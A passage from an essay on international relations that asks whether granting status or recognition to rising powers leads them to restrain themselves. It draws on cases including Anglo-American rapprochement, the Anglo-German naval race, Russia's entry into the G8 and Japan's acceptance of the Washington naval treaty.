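Other experiments and surveys have studied people who are not officials. In a companion experiment described in the *Introduction*, Renshon gave people a hypothetical investment decision and found that concern about status most affected those with a strong preference for hierarchy. A 1979 survey by Doran, Hill and Mladenka found that a sense of mismatched status predicted feelings of threat among people in the United States, Japan and Finland. More recently, Schulman used survey experiments to study how campaign rhetoric about threats to national status affects public expectations,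 as Bilgic, Prys-Hansen and Hoffmann (2025) report in *Novel Perspectives on Status in Global Politics*. Such rhetoric is one way a foreign snub could strengthen hardliners, as Ward's theory predicts.

### Rank, membership and cooperation

*The Status of Status in World Politics*, Macdonald and Parent's review of books by Renshon, Ward and Murray, identifies three weaknesses in this research. The first is that the research mixes status as rank with status as membership in a group. Renshon's status deficits measure only rank, so they are weak evidence about how a state would respond to being admitted to a group, and admission is much of what an established power can offer.

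Second, the correlation between status deficits and disputes fits two explanations that lead to different advice. In Renshon's account, governments calculate that a successful fight will change other states' beliefs. If so, an offer of status has to persuade third countries to rank the rival higher. In Ward's account, anger at blocked ambitions gives hardliners more influence at home, so the offer has to look respectful to the rival's public, whatever third countries think.

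Macdonald and Parent also argue that researchers have concentrated on conflict and neglected how status can promote cooperation. There is some evidence that it does. Renshon found that membership of intergovernmental organisations was associated with gains in status, particularly between 1961 and 2001. Bilgic and colleagues introduce case studies of countries including Nepal, which has sought recognition through peacekeeping and human rights reforms such as abolishing the death penalty, and Thailand, which gained influence at the World Health Assembly by training a skilled delegation. Both countries found ways to gain status that did not depend on arms, but neither had to give up military strength to do so.

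### Denying status and granting it

Statistical evidence on status deficits and experiments on status threats concern the effects of denying status, because they examine states or people who have too little status or fear losing it. *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (Barnhart 2017) also concerns denial, and argues that publicly humiliating events make states more likely to reassert their status. None of this establishes that granting status makes states more restrained. Granting it may have a weaker effect or none, since much psychological research suggests that people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size.

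In Renshon's laboratory study, writing about losing status made people feel lower in status, but people who wrote about gaining it did not feel reliably higher than those who wrote about a typical day (p = 0.16). The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the effects of threatening status, but almost none about the effects of offering it.

Network studies such as Duque's explain which states receive recognition, but not how those states behave afterwards. In *The Architecture of Recognition*, Acevedo Ossa also studies which states receive it, using interviews with diplomats in New York and data on which countries sponsor United Nations resolutions together. Acevedo Ossa tests the theory that governments grant recognition to states they see as both competent and well-intentioned. If the theory is correct, comparing recognised states with unrecognised ones would overstate how much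 recognition pacifies states, because those that receive it already seemed peaceful.

Evidence from China comes closer to comparing cases where status was granted with cases where it was refused. Yang's *The Multiple Audiences Dynamic of Status Dissatisfaction* uses archives from several countries to trace China's response to international environmental diplomacy from 1950 to 1972. Yang distinguishes recognition by stronger states from deference by weaker ones and argues that China became persistently defiant only when it had neither, between 1956 and 1970. When poorer countries deferred to China in 1971 and 1972, it joined the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm even though, in Yang's account, the superpowers still gave it little recognition.

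That would mean a rising power's behaviour does not depend only on the established powers. But the evidence covers one country in one field of diplomacy, and the coding is open to dispute because the years Yang describes as short of recognition from above include China's entry into the Security Council and President Nixon's visit to Beijing.

None of these studies offered anyone status in place of material gain. Players in the Island Game could keep their money or risk it for more, but they could not accept a public honour in return for giving up soldiers. A direct test of whether status can substitute for material gain would need to offer that trade and vary both the value of the honour and the number of soldiers given up for it. It would also need to include players who were gaining strength, because a rising power can often expect to obtain the capabilities later without a bargain.

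## What followed when recognition was granted, refused or left empty?

At the end of the nineteenth century Britain was the leading naval power and faced two rising ones, the United States and Germany. It gave way to the United States in one dispute after another and stayed at peace with it, but went to war with Germany in 1914. Michelle Murray attributes the difference to Britain recognising the United States as a great power and refusing to recognise Germany as one. Russia, which joined the Group of Seven (G7) in the late 1990s, was a weakened former superpower and not a rising power. But its entry comes closer to the policy of offering a seat instead of something more substantial, and many of the officials' records are now public.

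### Britain and the United States

The settlement grew out of a dispute from the American Civil War, when British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other cruisers for the Confederacy, which used them to destroy Northern merchant ships. Some American politicians wanted Canada as compensation. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain expressed regret that the ships had escaped from its ports and agreed to let five arbitrators in Geneva judge its conduct. In 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million, and in 1877 another commission awarded Britain $5.5 million for American use of fishing grounds off Canada. Both governments paid. Britain, the strongest naval power in the world, had accepted the same procedure as a republic that many Europeans still considered a second-rank power.

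In 1893 Britain and the United States raised their legations in each other's capitals to embassies. Great powers then exchanged ambassadors with one another and sent ministers, who ranked lower, to most other states. The upgrade was about as close to pure recognition as diplomacy allows, since it transferred no territory, money or votes. Two years later the United States came close to threatening Britain with war.

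In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration of the disputed border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". He relied on the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim since 1823 that European powers must not extend their hold in the Americas. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister and foreign secretary, took four months to reply that the doctrine had no place in international law. In December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to fund an American commission to decide the border, and said the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. The British cabinet decided in January 1896 to seek a settlement, and by November it had agreed with Washington on the terms of an arbitration.

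The tribunal gave Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed land in 1899. Two of its five judges were American and none was Venezuelan. Britain therefore kept most of the territory but conceded the United States' right to intervene in a quarrel between a European power and a Latin American state. This is the best episode for separating recognition from material concessions because Britain lost very little besides rank, although a right to intervene across a region is also a form of control over it.

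Later concessions were more plainly material. An 1850 treaty had barred Britain and the United States from exclusive control of a canal through Central America. In the Hay-Pauncefote Treaty of 1901, Britain gave up this veto and let the United States build and run a canal alone, provided that ships of all nations paid equal tolls. The final text omitted an earlier draft's ban on fortifications. The canal would allow American warships to move between the Atlantic and the Pacific without rounding South America.

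In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the lord chief justice of England settled the boundary between Alaska and Canada. The English judge voted with the Americans on the main points, and the Canadians refused to sign the award. Over the next few years Britain cut its naval forces in the Caribbean and withdrew its garrisons from Halifax and Esquimalt, the naval bases on Canada's two coasts.

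Britain had thus granted the United States both recognition and regional control. It recognized the United States by agreeing to arbitration on equal terms, exchanging ambassadors and publicly accepting the Monroe Doctrine, in a 1903 speech by Prime Minister Arthur Balfour. It also conceded the canal, the Alaskan coast and naval predominance in the Caribbean. Britain withheld little that the United States wanted. It kept Canada in the empire and retained its Caribbean colonies and its overall lead at sea, and the two countries made no alliance.

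Later disputes between Britain and the United States stayed small. When Congress exempted American coastal shipping from Panama Canal tolls in 1912, Britain protested that this broke the treaty, and Congress repealed the exemption in 1914. The United States entered the First World War on the British side in 1917. But recognition did not reduce the American demand for naval power. In 1916 Congress approved a building programme meant to give the country a fleet equal to any in the world, and the two navies remained rivals for most of the 1920s.

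Material interests can account for much of this history. According to *Great Rapprochement* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the historian Bradford Perkins argued in 1968 that the convergence resulted from America's growing ambitions and rapid industrialisation, and from Britain's need to concentrate on its African colonies and the German naval threat. In *The Fateful Triangle*, Mitrovich also treats Germany's rise as the development that transformed the Anglo-American rivalry.

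The German threat fits some of the dates better than others. It cannot explain the treaty of 1871, and Germany passed its first large naval law only in 1898. Germany did alarm London during the Venezuela crisis, when Kaiser Wilhelm II congratulated the Boers of the Transvaal on defeating a British raid, and the British cabinet turned to conciliation about a week later. By the time of the canal treaty and the Alaska award, Germany was building a large battle fleet, and Britain had good reason to bring ships home. Britain also had little hope of defending Canada against an American army.

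Because Britain gave up regional control along with recognition, we cannot tell from this case which of the two kept the peace. The exchange of ambassadors did not prevent a crisis two years later. Relations became secure only as Britain removed the main things the two countries might have fought over, often at the expense of Canada or Venezuela.

### Britain and Germany

Germany was already a great power, and in 1878 it had hosted the Congress of Berlin, where the powers settled the affairs of the Balkans. From the late 1890s its leaders claimed that it was a world power with a say in questions everywhere. Bernhard von Bülow, then in charge of foreign affairs, told parliament in December 1897 that Germany wanted to put nobody in the shade but demanded its own place in the sun. A naval law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and another in 1900 doubled the number to 38.

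Admiral Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval programme, reasoned that Britain would make concessions rather than risk crippling losses in a war with the German fleet. The ships were thus meant to put pressure on Britain as well as to signal Germany's rank, so evidence that Germans wanted them for prestige does not show that Britain was wrong to fear them.

Britain gave Germany some of what it wanted. In 1890 it exchanged the North Sea island of Heligoland for German concessions in East Africa. In 1898 it made a secret agreement on how the two countries might divide Portugal's African colonies, and in 1899 it gave up its claims in Samoa. But it refused an alliance, any naval ratio near equality and a free hand in Europe. It also supported France when Germany challenged French plans for Morocco in 1905 and 1911, and many Germans concluded that Britain meant to keep their country out of world affairs.

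The last serious attempt at a bargain came in February 1912, when the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. British ministers wanted Germany to drop or slow a new naval law. In return, they were ready to discuss colonies in Africa and to declare that Britain would not make an unprovoked attack on Germany. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a promise of British neutrality in any war in which Germany could not be called the aggressor. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused because such a promise might have left France and Russia to face Germany without British help. Germany published the naval bill in March, and the talks failed.

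Haldane's colonial proposals would have raised Germany's standing as a world power while requiring Britain to give up little. Germany would not abandon its naval programme in exchange, and asked instead for a change in the European balance of power. A defender of Murray could point out that Britain never offered real equality, since it wanted to limit the German fleet while keeping its own lead. But Britain was an island that imported much of its food, so equality at sea would have meant accepting the risk of a blockade.

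The naval race slowed after 1912 without an agreement. Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee in 1913 that Germany could accept a British lead of about sixteen to ten in battleships, and by then the government was directing new spending to the army. British and German diplomats also made progress on the Portuguese colonies and on a railway to Baghdad. Britain still went to war with Germany in August 1914, after Germany invaded Belgium on its way to attack France.

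The way Germans talked about the fleet gives good support to Murray's reading. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* describes how political campaigns made a first-rate navy an attribute of a strong nation, apart from strategy and the ratio of forces. When a British diplomat urged the Kaiser in 1908 to build more slowly, the Kaiser replied, by his own account, that he would rather fight, because national honour was at stake. While Haldane was in Berlin, Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, said in a speech that a navy was a necessity for Britain and more of a luxury for Germany. The German press treated the remark as an insult. It would have mattered much less to Germans if they had thought of the fleet only as a weapon.

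A simpler explanation for the British reaction is geography. The German battle fleet was based a few hundred miles across the North Sea, and Tirpitz had designed it for use there. The American fleet was across the Atlantic. Britain could therefore fear the German fleet and tolerate the American one even if it respected both countries equally.

The French navy is a useful test of the two explanations. Nobody in London doubted that France was a great power, yet in 1889 Parliament committed Britain to a fleet as strong as the next two combined, with France and Russia in mind. British fear of the French navy faded after 1904, though France's rank had not changed. The two governments had settled their disputes over Egypt and Morocco that year, and both had begun to worry about Germany. On this evidence, Britain's fear of a foreign fleet depended more on where the fleet was and what the two countries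 were quarrelling about than on whether Britain recognised its owner as a great power.

A third explanation is German domestic politics. The historian Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that the fleet grew out of a bargain in which industrialists got warship orders and landowners got tariffs on imported grain. The 1914-1918-online article also stresses domestic obstacles to disarmament, since cuts would have hurt particular industries, and parties, the public and the new mass media had come to support armament. It finds these pressures in every country involved. Britain was one of them and already had the highest rank at sea, so people could evidently support building battleships without feeling unrecognised.

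None of these explanations covers the whole case. Domestic politics helps to explain why Germany started building and found it hard to stop. Geography and the fleet itself explain most of the British response. Only Murray's theory explains why German leaders took proposals for limits as insults, which made the proposals harder to accept. But more British recognition would probably not have ended the rivalry without either a smaller German fleet or British neutrality in Europe.

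### Moscow and the meaning of equality

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations. The United States and the Soviet Union committed to respect each other's security interests on the basis of equality and disavowed efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense. The declaration acknowledged Soviet equality in words but set out no procedure for exercising it. Soviet leaders took equality to mean a joint say in settling crises around the world and the same freedom to seek influence that the United States enjoyed, while American leaders saw the text mainly as a promise of Soviet restraint. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Henry Kissinger worked to keep Moscow on the margins of the peace negotiations, and in 1975 the Soviet Union supported Cuban forces in Angola. Each side thought the other had broken its word.

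### How Russia was offered a place in the G8

By the mid-1990s Russia's economy had shrunk badly, and several of its former allies in central Europe were asking to join NATO. In May 1995 President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that he saw "nothing but humiliation" for Russia in the alliance's expansion. Goldgeier (2018), a former member of the Clinton administration, reports the remark in *Bill and Boris*, a study of the two men's declassified conversations.

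Clinton and Yeltsin discussed the G7 at the Kremlin in April 1996. Clinton said that the group coordinated fiscal policy among the richest countries, and that Mexico, South Korea and Brazil would ask to join if Russia did. Yeltsin accepted that Russia could not yet have full membership but rejected a "7 plus 1" formula, arguing that Russia was a great power and that the label affected how people thought about it. Goldgeier adds that the United States Treasury opposed admission because Russia's economy was small and not yet a market economy.

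Clinton went ahead partly to support Russian reform and partly because of NATO. His deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, recalled in a memoir that Clinton wanted Yeltsin to see other institutions opening their doors while Washington pressed him to accept NATO enlargement. In a February 1997 letter, the American diplomat Dennis Ross (1997) argued that the United States had real leverage. He wrote that the worst outcome for Yeltsin would be enlargement without an agreement between Russia and NATO, because nothing would expose Russian weakness more.

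Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki that March. In Clinton's briefing book, the Clinton Presidential Library's *Trip Book-POTUS Trip to Helsinki for Clinton/Yeltsin Summit, March 20-21, 1997* (2026), his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, advised him that he could "lean forward" when Yeltsin raised the G8. The advice on NATO was much firmer. Russia could have a "voice but not veto" in a new consultative council, and Clinton was not to delay enlargement or rule out any country as a future member.

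Yeltsin still opposed NATO enlargement. In the White House's *Morning Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), the American record of their first session, he called it a mistake and described an agreement with NATO as a "forced step". He asked Clinton for a secret promise that no former Soviet republic would join the alliance, mentioning Ukraine in particular. When Clinton refused, Yeltsin asked for a private assurance that the republics would at least not be in the first waves of new members, and Clinton refused that too.

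The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation from the March 21 Helsinki Summit Meetings* (1997) records that Clinton brought up the G8 over lunch as one of two matters of "symbolic importance". He proposed that Yeltsin attend the Denver summit that June from the beginning, with one press conference and all the leaders leaving together. If the Seven had financial business, they would hold a low-key meeting without a separate press conference. Yeltsin agreed at once. The plan was close in substance to the formula he had rejected the year before, but the public would see eight leaders instead of seven and a guest.

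At the same lunch, Yeltsin complained that the United States had refused to sell Russia supercomputers, which he said were for destroying nuclear missiles. "We are not enemies, but we are not yet friends," he told the Americans. Clinton thought that export restrictions might be the reason and promised to look into it. Yeltsin accepted the seat but still objected to the refusal, and nothing in the conversation suggests that he saw the seat as compensation for the supercomputers.

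Yeltsin also objected that American law did not treat Russia as a market economy. The deputy treasury secretary, Larry Summers, said that the title would bring Russia under more restrictive trade rules. When Berger repeated this in Paris in May, Goldgeier reports, Yeltsin still insisted that Russia had become a market economy. Goldgeier takes this as a sign of how much labels mattered to Yeltsin, and he did seem to prefer the title to a material benefit. Yeltsin may also have had a material motive. He had just asked about American anti-dumping duties, which officials calculate differently, and often less favourably, for countries without market status.

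### What each side thought it was trading

When Clinton and Yeltsin discussed NATO and the G8 at Helsinki, neither proposed that Russia accept enlargement in return for a G8 seat. The connection was political, because Yeltsin told Clinton he would fly home with "a very heavy burden", as Russians would think he had accepted enlargement, and the Americans wanted to give him a success to announce. Clinton presented the "Summit of the Eight" at their joint press conference (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). The next day Talbott told NATO representatives that the United States had achieved its goals in the statement on European security, according to a draft U.S. State Department cable.

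American officials acknowledged among themselves that they meant to change little. In the Clinton Presidential Library's *The President's Trip to Denver, Colorado for the Summit of the Eight* (2026), Clinton's advisers suggest ways to give Yeltsin "a sense of an increased role without altering current arrangements". For example, if Yeltsin asked to host a summit in Moscow, Clinton could offer him a meeting of ministers there instead. They expected Yeltsin to treat Denver as acceptance of Russia's "world-power status" and as proof of it for his audience at home. They also thought his place at the main table would help him get economic reforms through the Russian parliament.

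The Seven met without Yeltsin one afternoon in Denver to discuss the world economy, financial stability and aid to Ukraine after the Chernobyl disaster. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin wanted to keep a separate finance ministers' group. He told Clinton that Russia was a large borrower from the IMF, while the Seven managed the Fund as lenders, and that Russia's financial system was too undeveloped for it to help with exchange rates and financial stability. These objections were reasonable, but they meant Russia would stay out of the work for which the G7 had been founded.

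The seat still gave Russia some influence, because the eight leaders had to agree on the wording of a joint communiqué. Tarnoff and Larson (1997) give an example in *The Denver Summit of the Eight*, a memorandum they submitted for Secretary of State Madeleine Albright to send to Clinton. The United States wanted a strong statement on Iran, but Russia would not accept harsher language than the previous year's. Some American allies also preferred a softer line, and officials were looking for a compromise. The memorandum also recommends giving Yeltsin "enough room to claim progress" while keeping core financial questions among the Seven.

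Japan hoped to get something more tangible in return for Russia's seat. It had long opposed full Russian membership, partly because of a dispute over islands north of Japan that Soviet troops seized in 1945. The Denver briefing book mentions reports that Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto might support Russia's entry in exchange for Yeltsin's help in resolving the dispute. One senior Japanese official suggested that Tokyo could lead the push for full membership if Russia responded well, but Russia has kept the islands.

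The immediate returns for Russia were modest. The Jamestown Foundation's *Denver Summit Produces Modest Economic Results for Russia* found no sign of an economic reward for accepting NATO enlargement and no apparent progress on joining the World Trade Organization. Russia did join the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that negotiates debts. The Spokesman-Review quoted Clinton praising Russia's "sweeping integration" into the world's decision-making institutions. Russia had signed an agreement with NATO in May, and in July the alliance invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join.

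### From Birmingham to suspension

The group met as the G8 in Birmingham in 1998, but the G7 finance ministers kept meeting without Russia. Russia strongly opposed NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, which began in March 1999, but G8 membership gave it no way to stop the campaign. In June, after Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina, Clinton warned Yeltsin that the crisis would spoil the coming G8 summit in Cologne, which was meant to celebrate Russia's part in the peace. Goldgeier counts Yeltsin's desire for honour at Cologne among the key factors in the settlement, along with Russia's weakness and his friendship with Clinton. Standing affected Russian behaviour in this case mainly because Yeltsin risked losing that honour.

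Russia hosted the G8 summit for the first time in 2006, in St Petersburg, and kept its place in the group after its war with Georgia in 2008. In March 2014 it annexed Crimea from Ukraine, and six days later the other seven leaders suspended it and cancelled their attendance at a summit planned for Sochi. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, replied that nobody could be expelled from an informal club and that Russia would not cling to the format. Earlier that month Russia had used its Security Council veto, which the other powers could not take away, to block a resolution against the referendum it was organising in Crimea.

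Russia's weakness is the best rival explanation for its restraint in the 1990s. Yeltsin could not stop NATO's enlargement, he depended on Western support for IMF loans, and Clinton offered at Helsinki to help finance $4 billion of investment in Russia. A government in that position might well have signed an agreement with NATO even without a place at the summit. The later break also has explanations other than status. Yeltsin had cared about Ukraine's future in 1997 for reasons of security and regional control, and a seat in the G8 did not settle that question. By 2014 Russia was stronger and needed Western money less.

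### Influence, permanence and unsettled disputes

The three main cases differ in what recognition let the recipient do, how easily others could withdraw it, and whether it left a serious material dispute unresolved.

| Case | Influence that came with the grant | Ease of withdrawal | Material dispute left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1871–1903 | Large: control of the canal and a leading role in the Americas | Low: Britain would have had to challenge American power | No major one |
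| Germany, 1890–1914 | Limited: some colonial deals, with no agreement on the fleet or neutrality | Low for territory already exchanged; the 1912 offers never took effect | Yes: the fleet and the balance of power in Europe |
| Russia, 1997–2014 | Some over G8 statements, none over G7 finance or NATO decisions | High: the other seven leaders suspended Russia within days | Yes: NATO enlargement and Ukraine |

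The outcomes correspond most closely to whether the powers settled their disputes. Britain and the United States settled their main disputes and stayed at peace, while in the other two cases the established powers offered or granted some standing but the quarrel continued. Three cases are weak evidence, especially as the United States also received the most influence and the most durable concessions. The French example also supports this explanation, because Britain feared France, a recognised great power, less once the two had settled their colonial disputes.

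An established power risks less by granting a seat it can easily take back, and at Cologne the prospect of losing an honour may have encouraged Russia to cooperate. But a recipient that expects to lose the seat in any serious quarrel has little reason to make lasting concessions for it. The threat of losing the seat also fails once the recipient values something else more, as Russia valued Crimea by 2014.

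The recipients wanted influence, but they also cared about appearances. Yeltsin cared a great deal about who came to the press conference. He also kept asking for supercomputers, better trade terms and limits on NATO, which suggests that he wanted the symbols in addition to material gains, not instead of them. Germany refused to limit its forces in return for recognition in 1912, and Britain did not ask the United States to make such a bargain.

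## Has a rising power ever accepted fewer capabilities in return for standing?

Japan came closest in 1922, when it signed a treaty that limited its battle fleet to three-fifths of the American or British tonnage. It remained a party until the treaty expired at the end of 1936. India turned down a harsher bargain in 1968, when it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and give up the right to nuclear weapons. It later built them, and between 2005 and 2008 the United States persuaded other governments to accept India's position in practice and to sell it reactors and fuel. Neither case was purely an exchange of weapons for standing, because Japan also got military and financial benefits from its restraint, and India gave up very little of its weapons programme.

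### The racial equality clause

Japan was one of the five leading victors of the First World War. At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 it gained a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations, Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shandong, and control of Germany's islands in the North Pacific. It also wanted a racial equality clause in the League's covenant. The commission drafting the covenant rejected the clause in February and a milder wording for the preamble in April. Most members supported the milder version. A press cable from that month in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, put the vote at eleven to six. But Woodrow Wilson, the American president and the commission's chairman, ruled that the decision had to be unanimous.

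Shimazu (1995), in *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference*, finds several motives behind Japan's proposed racial equality clause. Japan wanted to confirm its great-power rank by securing equality with the Western powers. It also wanted to ease restrictions on Japanese emigrants, and Prime Minister Hara Takashi needed a success to show Japanese who distrusted the League. The government did not originally intend to demand equality for all races, and it was ruling Korea as a colony at the time. Australia feared that the clause would open its borders to Asian immigrants, Britain supported Australia, and Wilson put the League ahead of almost everything else.

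Makino Nobuaki, one of the Japanese delegates, warned the other powers about the consequences of a refusal. In a speech that Oh quotes, he called pride "one of the most forceful and sometimes uncontrollable causes of human action". Japan already had a permanent seat in the League's highest body and had gained territory, but its leaders found the vote humiliating. The seat gave Japan membership but did not settle whether the other members regarded it as an equal.

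### The Washington bargain

Two years later the United States invited Japan to a conference on naval arms. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened it in November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan build no capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years and scrap those under construction. Their fleets would then stay in a ratio of 5:5:3.

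Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage rather than 60. According to 1914-1918-online, its planners thought 70 per cent was the least that would let them win a war against the United States in the western Pacific. Oh explains that they assumed an attacking fleet had to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defending one. An American fleet of 100 would be 1.43 times as strong as a Japanese fleet of 70, which was too little, but 1.67 times as strong as a fleet of 60. American planners had reached much the same conclusion, so they asked for the lower ratio.

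The treaty set the ratio the Americans wanted. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) limits capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's ratio to the two leading navies is the same for aircraft carriers, with limits of 81,000 tons for Japan and 135,000 for each of the other two. A 70 per cent ratio would have allowed Japan 367,500 tons of capital ships. The extra 52,500 tons equals one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

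Japan's delegates disagreed about whether to accept. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji called the proposal outrageous and regarded 70 per cent as the lowest ratio Japan could accept. His superior, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo (no relation), led the delegation. According to Oh, he admitted that the demand for 70 per cent made sense in purely naval terms, but he argued that Japan would be more secure if it improved its international position and cooperated with the United States and Britain. A policy memorandum for the conference set the aim of removing Japan's reputation as a militaristic and aggressive nation. Kato Tomosaburo won the approval of the navy's senior leaders, and Japan signed in February 1922.

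American conduct seems to have helped. Japanese delegates reported that Hughes took care not to hurt their feelings, and contrasted this with their treatment in Paris. The United States also offered to scrap far more tonnage than it asked Japan to scrap, and participants in a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) thought this display of fairness influenced Japan's decision. In Rohan Mukherjee's account for LSE, Japan accepted the limits to keep its place in the "Big Three" with Britain and the United States.

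### What Japan received besides rank

Kato Tomosaburo also obtained a military concession. Article XIX of the treaty barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications, or enlarging existing ones, in many of their Pacific territories. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands, but not Hawaii, for the United States; Hong Kong for Britain; and Formosa and several island chains for Japan. An American fleet sent to fight near Japan would therefore have had to operate thousands of miles from its nearest fully developed base. This made up for at least part of the missing ten points, because a fleet loses fighting strength when it cannot refuel and repair nearby.

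Money was another reason for Japan to accept. In 1920 military spending took 47.8 per cent of the Japanese budget. Kato Tomosaburo said in December 1921 that Japan was struggling to pay for its building programme, could not match further American expansion, and could borrow abroad only from the United States. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American assessment written two months after the signing, likewise held that ruinous naval costs and fear of isolation had forced Japan to attend. By 1930 the military's share of the budget had fallen to 28.4 per cent.

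Japan also gained from the treaty's limits on the American fleet. As the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes, Kato saw that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat in the Pacific. Without a treaty, Japan's fleet might have fallen below 60 per cent of the American one if Congress had paid for the ships the United States had planned. But Congress was reluctant to pay, and in the following years the United States did not even build up to the treaty limits, so Japan might have done better in an open race. Kato could not know this in 1921, and he expected Japan to lose such a race.

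American codebreakers had meanwhile learned how far Japan would go. The US Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a biography of the man who ran the codebreaking office, describes a telegram that Tokyo sent its delegates on 28 November. It authorised them to accept 5:5:3 if pressed, to avoid a clash with Britain and America. Yardley's staff had decoded it by 2 December, and Hughes held firm until Japan gave way. According to the NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), the decoded messages from the conference were of mixed importance but helped the Americans bring Japan down to its minimum.

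The codebreaking helps to explain why Japan got 60 per cent instead of something between 60 and 70, but not why Tokyo was already willing to accept 60. Because Hughes bargained Japan down to its real minimum, the treaty is unusually good evidence of what Japan would accept. That minimum had a military condition. In the version of the telegram that Yardley later published, Tokyo told its delegates that if they fell back to the lowest ratio, they should seek a guarantee that Pacific defences would at least not grow.

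Oh argues that Japan's leaders had both a status motive and a material one, and that a rising power is most likely to restrain itself when it has both. The evidence from 1921 fits this view. Kato Tomosaburo plainly valued Japan's position among the powers, and he overruled officers who made a serious military case. But Japan was never offered status alone, and the terms it accepted made its navy cheaper and its home waters harder to attack. Japan also lost a mark of status at the same conference, which ended the alliance it had held with Britain since 1902.

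### The Immigration Act of 1924

In 1924 the US Congress barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship. This excluded all Japanese immigrants, because the Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that Japanese people were ineligible. Since 1908 Japan had voluntarily limited emigration to the United States to avoid such a law. Hughes opposed the exclusion and pointed out that an ordinary quota would admit fewer than 250 Japanese a year. Congress had insulted a partner in the naval treaty to keep out very few people, which makes the act a nearly pure case of injury to status.

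Protests broke out across Japan. Mukherjee says in the LSE article that Japan saw the act as a betrayal of its sacrifices at Washington, and that this led it to reject the naval system later, as Institutional Status Theory would predict.

Oh disputes this because Japan kept cooperating for another six years. The foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, thought protests would achieve nothing and dropped them. In 1927 Japan attended another naval conference, this time in Geneva, which failed mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree. Before that conference a senior admiral, Nomura Kichisaburo, argued that 60 per cent would also be acceptable for smaller warships. In 1928 a navy research committee reported a majority view that the Washington system had benefited Japan.

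Mukherjee can also cite the navy's behaviour during the 1920s, when it improved the quality of its ships and built more of the types whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty restricted the size and guns of cruisers but not their number. Oh regards this building as a sensible response to having fewer battleships, and it began before 1924. Either way, Japan's restraint covered only part of its navy. A state that accepts a limit on one weapon can put some of the savings into another, so Japan gave up less naval power than the limit on capital ships suggests.

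Hostility to the treaty also predated the Immigration Act. A revised defence policy of February 1923 treated the United States as a likely enemy and cited economic conflict and anti-Japanese feeling in California. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses the navy's records to trace opposition that grew through the decade, particularly on the Naval General Staff. The act gave these officers a better argument, but they did not yet control policy.

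### From the London treaty to withdrawal

At the London conference of 1930, the three main naval powers agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships before 1937 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) and limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the first time. Japan got a little under 70 per cent of the American tonnage in these smaller ships overall, and equality in submarines. Its navy had recovered most of what it wanted in the new categories. When the delegates returned to Tokyo that June, a cheering crowd met them at the station.

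Within four years Japan had decided to leave the naval treaties. The Depression reached Japan in 1930, just after the government had returned to the gold standard and cut spending. The politicians who had defended the treaties had also defended these economic policies, and the crisis discredited both. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. In 1932 extremists murdered the former finance minister Inoue Junnosuke, and naval officers and army cadets murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. Much of the public admired Inukai's killers, and the courts gave them light sentences. Over the next two years the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out senior officers who supported the treaties.

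In September 1931 the Japanese army began conquering Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The League's criticism of the conquest led Japan to leave in 1933, which Ward reads as a protest. Oh notes a more practical reason, which is that Japanese leaders expected economic sanctions and probable expulsion after the army invaded the Chinese province of Rehe that February. They had not fully decided to leave until then. Control of Manchuria also gave Japan a stronger military reason to want a larger fleet, because it now had to defend the territory against possible American interference.

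The navy was also trying to influence public opinion. *Return to great power competition*, a study of its publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the debate after the London conference and the Manchurian crisis, and tried from mid-1933 to regain it by making its own case to the public. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all three navies. That December it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second London conference.

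Japanese diplomats explained the demand as a matter of status. Matsudaira Tsuneo, who had negotiated the 1930 compromise, told the American delegate Norman Davis in 1934 that resentment of the Immigration Act was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio. President Franklin Roosevelt called this "nothing more or less than a smoke screen". He had some reason to doubt it, since Matsudaira had accepted an unequal ratio six years after the act. In 1934 Matsudaira also proposed that Japan and the United States recognise each other's predominance in the western and eastern Pacific, which the United States refused to do. The proposal shows that the Japanese government was seeking regional control as well as equality.

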